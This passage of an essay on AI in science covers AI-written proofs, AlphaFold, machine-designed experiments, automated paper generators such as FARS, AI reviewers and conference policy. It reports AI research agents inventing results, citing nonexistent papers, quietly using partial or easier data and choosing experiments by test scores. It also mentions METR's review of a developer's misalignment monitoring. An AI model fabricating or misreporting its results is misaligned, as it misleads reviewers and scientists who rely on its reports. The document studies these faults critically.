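Other people, mostly working with AI, soon began to explain the argument. McBurnett lists a 265-page exposition written by three AI systems directed by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola and Claude wrote a 73-page account that marks the steps they still take on trust. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of functions, although the result depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not yet formalised.

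None of this means that mathematicians now understand the proof. A shorter proof isn't always clearer, and an AI-written exposition can contain mistakes that the Lean checkers don't detect. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. But that work began almost at once, and it could begin only because Alpöge had published a result that people knew was worth explaining. If progress includes *enabling* people to understand something, as it does on Dellsén's later account, the unexplained code was already a step forward.

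### Prediction without explanation

AlphaFold gives correct answers without the reasons for them. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a particular shape. Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, notes that AlphaFold predicts this shape but does not show the underlying physics, the route the chain takes, or the range of shapes a protein moves between. Many scientists therefore consider the protein folding problem unsolved.

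On Bird's account, AlphaFold has clearly led to progress wherever biologists have good reason to trust its predictions. Dellsén's account is harder to apply because he mentions predicting as well as explaining. But he requires that scientists grasp *how* to predict, and biologists who look up a structure don't, just as a sailor can read the time of high tide from a table without knowing that the Moon affects the tides.

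Still, a biologist may want to understand something other than folding. If a drug sticks to one protein and not to a similar one, their shapes may explain why, even if nobody knows how the proteins folded into them. AlphaFold has probably helped people understand what proteins do, though it has explained little about how they fold. So whether anyone understands a machine's result depends on which question they want it to answer.

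The missing explanation becomes a practical problem when conditions change. AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses. Meteorites contain hundreds of others, and Walker says the data needed to extend the model to them don't exist. A good theory of folding might still cover proteins made from them, because the same physical forces would apply. It might also help with illnesses such as Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, in which a protein folds into the wrong shape.

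### Experiments that machines designed

The physicist Mario Krenn has spent years trying to understand what his own programs discover. The programs search for ways to arrange the parts of a physics experiment to produce a desired effect. Separate software can confirm that a design works, but understanding the design usually takes weeks. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that one program led in 2017 to the discovery of a new way to entangle photons, or link them so that their properties can't be described separately.

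To speed this up, Krenn needed a definition of understanding. He took one from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand something when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations. Krenn and his colleagues then built a program called Theseus, which represents each experiment as a graph (a set of points joined by lines) and removes everything the experiment doesn't need. When Theseus found a way to produce a particular kind of entanglement in simple systems, the researchers immediately saw why it worked and extended it to more complex ones.

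Theseus is good evidence that people can sometimes make machine discoveries easier to understand by changing how the machine searches. But the researchers had a simple way to draw the experiments, and other fields may not have one.

They have had less success understanding AI designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space. With Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, Krenn used AI to find more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than those that hundreds of physicists had developed over decades. The team could calculate how each design would perform, even by hand, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't see the overall idea that made the designs work.

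A machine's solution may be better than any human one without containing new ideas that people can learn from, though Krenn and Champion assume otherwise. A design could be better because fifty small adjustments happen to work well together, with no general principle behind them. This may be partly true of GPT-5's best recipes for making proteins. In such cases, there might be nothing for people to understand beyond the calculation itself.

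### Science that stays alien

Krenn and Champion discuss a Ted Chiang short story in which genetically modified "metahumans" make all the discoveries, and ordinary scientists have stopped doing original research and try to interpret the metahumans' findings. They think we are close to such a world. They point out that people use simplified models because human memory is small and human calculation is slow, so a machine without these limits might develop theories that have no simple version. If so, knowledge could keep growing after human understanding had stopped, and whether most of science counted as progress would depend on which of the two accounts of progress we accepted.

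Mathematicians can prove that some theorems have only proofs far longer than their statements. Suppose that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, where f is a formula that a computer can evaluate. A computer could then determine whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement. So for any such f, however fast it grows, some provable statements have no proof within its limit, and a theorem that takes a few pages to state could have a shortest proof that would take more than a lifetime to read.

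This argument doesn't show whether any of those theorems are interesting. The evidence from the famous AI results is fairly encouraging. Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to understand at first, but Tao published a "digestion" of it the same month (cited in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, 2026). The Riemann proof seems hard mainly because it is long and draws on a lot of existing mathematics. Torres reports that one number theorist thinks it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador isn't a mathematician, and the analysis of the proof has only begun. But people should find an argument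 made of familiar parts easier to learn than one that needs new concepts.

The detector designs are the best evidence on the other side, but weak evidence that a result will *never* make sense. A small team studied them for half a year, and most of the research community has not tried to understand them. The four-colour theorem is a longer test. For decades after its computer-assisted proof in 1976, mathematicians had no short argument for why four colours are enough.

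AI might also get better at explaining. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would answer questions, draw diagrams, set exercises and keep track of what a student has understood. They knew of no practical attempt to build one for new scientific discoveries. The AI-written accounts of the Riemann proof are a start, but Tao complained in August that AI tends to spend too long on trivial steps and too little on the most original ones, which are the ones a student needs to learn.

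A machine could also offer a simple story that makes people feel they understand a result when they don't. De Regt's definition suggests a test for this. Researchers could have an AI system teach a group of physicists about the new detectors, then make small changes to the designs and ask the physicists to predict, without calculating, whether each change would make the detector more or less sensitive. If they did better than a similar group who had only read the designs, they would have learned something real about how the detectors work. A few famous examples can't show whether people's understanding is keeping up as AI improves, but repeating such tests would.

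## What automation does to researchers, journals and accountability

A machine's result adds to science only if researchers have the time to read it and the skill to judge it. Automation threatens both, because it makes papers much easier to produce and takes over some of the work through which young scientists learn to judge them.

### Papers at a thousand dollars each

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe how The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produces a paper in four phases:

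1. Given an area of machine learning, the program builds up a list of ideas and discards any that look too much like published work.
2. It writes code to test an idea and runs the experiments. The more advanced version tries many variations and develops the best ones further.
3. It fills in a blank conference template, section by section, from its notes and graphs, and searches for papers to cite.
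4. A second program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished paper.

Lu and colleagues submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept", and the organisers said they would probably have accepted it. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. People had also picked out the most promising work at each stage, so the typical paper was probably worse.

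FARS, a similar system from the company Analemma, is more informative because its developers published everything it wrote. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers about AI, for about $1,120 each. People gave it nine topics to start from, but more than half of the papers were about something else.

In FARS, several agents propose and criticise ideas, and another turns each accepted idea into an ordered list of experiments. Tang and colleagues added this step because current models tend to rush through long projects and declare them finished too early. The software then assigns the experiments one at a time and requests further analysis only if the main results justify it. Before any writing starts, another agent links each planned claim to its evidence.

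Volunteers scored 140 of the papers from 0 to 10, with 6 as the standard for acceptance. The average paper scored 3.23, and no reviewer gave any paper more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers reached the standard. Reviewers liked the presentation better than the contribution, and 93% of the reviews criticised the experiments. For 39 papers, at least one reviewer reported an integrity problem, such as invented results or references to papers that don't exist.

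The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter, but two of them had also helped write the report on FARS. The reviewers didn't score any human-written papers for comparison.

If two papers in 95 are good enough, FARS spends more than $50,000 on each acceptable one, which is still cheap for research. But volunteer reviewers also have to read the other 93, and Analemma's costs don't include their time. A company could produce papers this way and leave most of the work to reviewers.

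### Faults that a finished paper hides

Bad papers do less damage if readers can recognise them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults that readers might miss in the work of Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a puzzle that the models could not have seen in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and the systems have to build a program that predicts whether a row obeys a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

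The table shows the four tests and their main results.

| Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose four of 20 datasets that differ in difficulty | Chose the first four listed in 82% of the runs in which it chose any | 47% of choices came from the easiest group when it could see earlier scores, 18% when it couldn't |
| Work with partly wrong labels, so that honest accuracy should not exceed 70% or 80% | One run in 20 went slightly over | Five runs in 20 went over, four of them reporting 97% or more |
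| Report results when two measures are equally good | Followed the order of the instructions | Used neither measure in 40% of runs |
| Pick the best of five experiments after the testers reverse their test scores | Picked the weakest one in 10% of trials, up from 1% | Picked the weakest one in 49% of trials, up from none |

Neither system trained its programs on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either chose a measure because it made the results look better. The impossible accuracies came from runs in which The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, which its papers did not always mention.

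The last test found the most serious fault. Researchers set aside test data to use once, at the end. If a system instead tries many methods on that data and reports the best score, the result may be due to luck. If 20 useless methods each have an independent 5% chance of looking good, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

To test whether the systems select results this way, Luo and colleagues gave them five experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, which researchers may properly use to choose between experiments. They then swapped only the test scores, giving the weakest experiment the best score. A careful researcher would make the same choice as before, but The AI Scientist switched to the weakest experiment about half the time.

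Luo and colleagues next asked an AI model to audit the projects for all four faults. Half of the projects had the fault in question. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and the logs of what the system had done. The researchers therefore want journals and conferences to require code and logs. The reviewers of FARS had this kind of access, which may be one reason they found so many problems.

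Better records help, but an automatic audit of them isn't enough. Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 projects in 1,000 had a fault, the auditor would catch about 78 of them but also flag 270 sound ones. People would have to check every flagged project, and more than three-quarters of those would be sound.

The systems and the auditor all used models from 2025, so the exact numbers are out of date. The selection fault comes from how people designed these two programs and is not inherent to automation. Developers can fix it simply by hiding the test scores from the software until it has made its choice.

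### AI reviewers

If software can write more papers than people can read, software could also review them. Lu and colleagues found that their Automated Reviewer predicted ICLR's decisions about as well as human reviewers at another conference predicted one another's. Both scored 66% on

balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) / 2

But human reviewers often rejected good papers, while the Automated Reviewer often accepted bad ones. On papers from 2025, the Automated Reviewer would have accepted 83% of those the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected. The figures for human reviewers were 48% and 17%. Accepting bad papers is the more serious mistake when most submissions are weak and easy to produce.

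A different AI reviewer also scored the FARS papers generously, giving them an average of 5.00, well above the human average of 3.23. It gave 2.29 to papers from the first version of The AI Scientist, so it may be better at ranking papers than at deciding which to accept. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a tool meant to help experts who oversee automated research decide what to read first. It was tried on the first 103 FARS papers and their AI reviews. This seems a sensible use of AI reviewers, as long as people remember that the scores are generous.

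Conferences are trying other ways to combine human and AI review. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, says in its 2027 *Call for Papers* that authors will receive an AI review along with the human ones and can reply to both.

### A conference doubles in size

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. If every paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 committee members would have to do about 50, compared with about 24 for 800 papers, unless they find outside help.

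STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that submissions to two related conferences had grown by 50% and 66% in a year, and that ICLR's had tripled to 60,000. STOC's organisers also worry about quality, because AI now lets people solve important problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. People also attend conferences to meet and learn, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions about a paper is no use to the audience.

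They therefore adopted several rules as an experiment. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors give their names, and the organisers post every paper publicly. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use, and reviewers may use it too if the authors consent. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but if they do, they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The talk directly tests whether the authors understand their paper, and it is hard to give a good one about a result that nobody understands. It will also penalise people who understand their work but explain it badly, perhaps because they are nervous or speaking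 a foreign language.

The limit of five papers can do little to reduce the total when many people submit one or two each. Even with the limit, the organisers received 1,665 submissions, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 they had thought reasonable to expect. More submissions are not always harmful, because some may be good papers that their authors could not have written without AI, but reviewers need time to identify them.

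### More papers, fewer topics

Scientists could publish many more papers and still cover a shrinking range of subjects. The best evidence comes from a study that critics of automated science cite, Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. It covers 41.3 million papers and finds that scientists who use AI publish more papers, receive 4.84 times as many citations as those who don't use it, and start to lead research projects 1.37 years earlier.

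To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a point that lies close to those of papers on similar subjects. They took random batches of papers, found the centre c of each batch, and measured how far its most distant paper p<sub>i</sub> lay from the centre:

extent = max |p<sub>i</sub> − c|

The typical range of topics was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. One unusual paper can strongly affect this measure, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed more crowding. Papers that cite the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues see this as a sign that many people are working separately on a popular problem, rather than building on each other's work as they would in a new field.

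Their best explanation is that AI tools work well where there is already a lot of data, so scientists who want results choose those areas. This is a good decision for each scientist, but if everyone makes it, questions with little data get less attention. They give the origins of natural phenomena as one example.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists in crowded, data-rich fields may simply have more use for AI, in which case the crowding came first. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and most of those used methods older than language models, though early results for language models look similar. AI systems tend to propose similar hypotheses, which could make the narrowing worse once they choose the topics themselves.

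The narrowing is not inevitable. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* suggests paying scientists to gather new kinds of data and to work where data are scarce. A robotic laboratory could help gather new kinds of data because it runs its own experiments and doesn't have to rely on published results.

### Fewer places for beginners

Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. That is 31% fewer, while the number of established scientists was only 11% lower. Junior scientists who use AI advance faster, but there may be fewer entry-level positions for them.

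Early-career mathematicians are worried about this. The MIT survey in which most of them felt less motivated began as a small project by three graduate students who wanted to write to their department about AI. It spread to nearly 60 universities, and about 70% of the 268 respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, notes that the respondents answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

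The survey question, which Romero quotes, asked about the *probability* of staying, though DeepTech describes the result as a falling willingness to stay. People who want to stay as much as ever can still give a lower probability if they expect no job. The survey also spread informally, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. It shows that many young mathematicians are discouraged, but not that 70% of them will leave.

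The survey also shows that respondents feel they have little choice about using AI. More than half of those who use it in their research don't like using it, yet more than 60% pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month, usually out of a modest stipend. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in publishing.

AI isn't the only thing that discourages young scientists. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) reports that fewer young researchers plan academic careers and more doubt the value of a PhD, while American policy on funding and international students is changing. Universities could do a lot to keep their young mathematicians by offering secure jobs, whatever happens with AI.

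### Skills that nobody practises

People who remain in science may lose the ability to check what machines do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in a 1983 article on industrial automation. When machines do the routine work, operators have to step in only when something goes badly wrong, and by then they are out of practice.

da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, expect the same in self-driving laboratories. An experienced chemist may notice that a pipette feels wrong, or that a result is too good for the equipment. A student who has only ever watched robots would not have learned this, and even the experienced chemist will forget it eventually.

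In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, announced that it had made 41 new compounds in less than three weeks. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new, and the journal Nature later published a correction. Palgrave and Schoop could check the claim because they knew how to analyse such data themselves. If chemists stop learning how, similar mistakes may stay in the literature.

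This argument does not rest on a measurement of lost skill. The more direct evidence is still the experiment in which people who had AI help understood a new programming library less well, and it was far too short to show what happens to a profession. But there is reason to take the argument seriously before better evidence arrives, because a field that has lost a skill may have nobody left to teach it.

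In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) advises students to "make the most of AI in order to know more mathematics." By this standard, students use AI well when they ask it to explain a proof, but not when they ask it for a proof to submit unread. Laboratories could do something similar by having students run some experiments by hand, though this would take time that students competing for jobs may not feel able to spare.

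### Who answers for the work

Most rules about AI in research make a person responsible for the work. The STOC conference requires every author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. According to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing banned AI-written text in 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it. Authors remain fully responsible for their papers and still can't name an AI system as an author.

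An author gets credit for a paper and also has to answer for it. If the paper turns out to be wrong, other scientists can ask the author for an explanation and trust the author less in future. If it is fraudulent, the author's university can fire them. An AI system can write an explanation, but as Heidari and Mohseni point out, it has no reputation to lose. The system may no longer exist by the time someone finds the mistake. When Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist, they had to replace one of its models because the developer was retiring that model.

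The rule does not guarantee that anyone has checked the work. FARS wrote nearly ten papers a day, so a person who signed all of them would have had to check one every two and a half hours, day and night. Analemma instead had people check a small selection for accuracy and honest citations before posting them to a preprint server, and left the others on its own website. A signature can show that someone checked a paper only if people sign no more papers than they can read. This is a better argument for STOC's limit of five papers than the limit's effect on the total number of papers.

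AI developers could share responsibility for faulty research by accepting liability for it, just as drug makers are liable for their products. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes systems that track which agent or person did each part of a project, so that others can assign credit and liability. This would make mistakes easier to trace, but people would still have to decide who is liable when an agent makes a mistake by itself.

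King warns that one faulty model could spread the same error through thousands of results. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of measurement. If two laboratories use unrelated systems, both will make the mistake about one time in 10,000. If they use the same system, both will make it one time in 100, and the second laboratory will seem to have confirmed the first. Human scientists share mistakes too, but each of them reasons separately.

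King also warns about concentrated power. A few companies own the strongest models, and some of the best mathematics of 2026 came from models that nobody else could use. Those companies could decide which questions get answered and who sees the answers first. FARS produced 166 papers for $186,000, which many universities could afford. That is slightly reassuring, but most of the papers were poor, so universities may still depend on a company for the best research.

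Scientists who depend on a company's model also have to trust that it isn't misaligned, or pursuing aims its developers never intended. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic withheld some evidence from the public version, and that evidence made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

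METR was concerned with catastrophes, not bad papers, and it studied only one developer. But its reason for agreeing with Anthropic is a poor one for scientists to rely on, because it gets weaker as the models improve. Someone who signs a paper can check its code and data but not whether the model that wrote the code was trustworthy, and at the moment the model's developer can't show this with confidence either.

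### If nobody counted papers

The flood of conference submissions and the crowding of scientists into subjects where results come quickly are mostly due to incentives that are older than AI. Automation has made both problems worse by making papers easier to produce. If universities stopped counting papers when they hired and promoted people, much of the flood would probably go away, since few people would bother to submit work they didn't understand. Scientists would also have less reason to choose subjects for quick results. The blogger tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, makes this argument about mathematics and fears that many young mathematicians will leave within five years. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth.

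Changing what universities reward would not remove the other harms, because they come from automation itself. Two laboratories that used the same faulty model would still make the same mistake, students who never did an experiment would still not know how, and an AI system would still have nothing to lose if it was wrong. Young researchers who want their work to matter would still be unhappy if machines did it better. Changing the rewards could, however, give people more time to practise and to check results.

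Human scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished because they do little for a career, and automation can correct this. FARS wrote up its failures along with its successes, and reviewers praised one of its better papers for a negative result. The one paper by The AI Scientist that met the workshop's standard also reported a negative result.

New kinds of credit could encourage people to do the same. Tao's proposal would reward mathematicians for digesting proofs, work that the flood of new proofs has made scarce. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests markets in which agents and people are paid for each contribution, and discusses how to price negative results. Such a market would need careful rules, because an agent paid for every failed experiment could report huge numbers of them just to collect the money.
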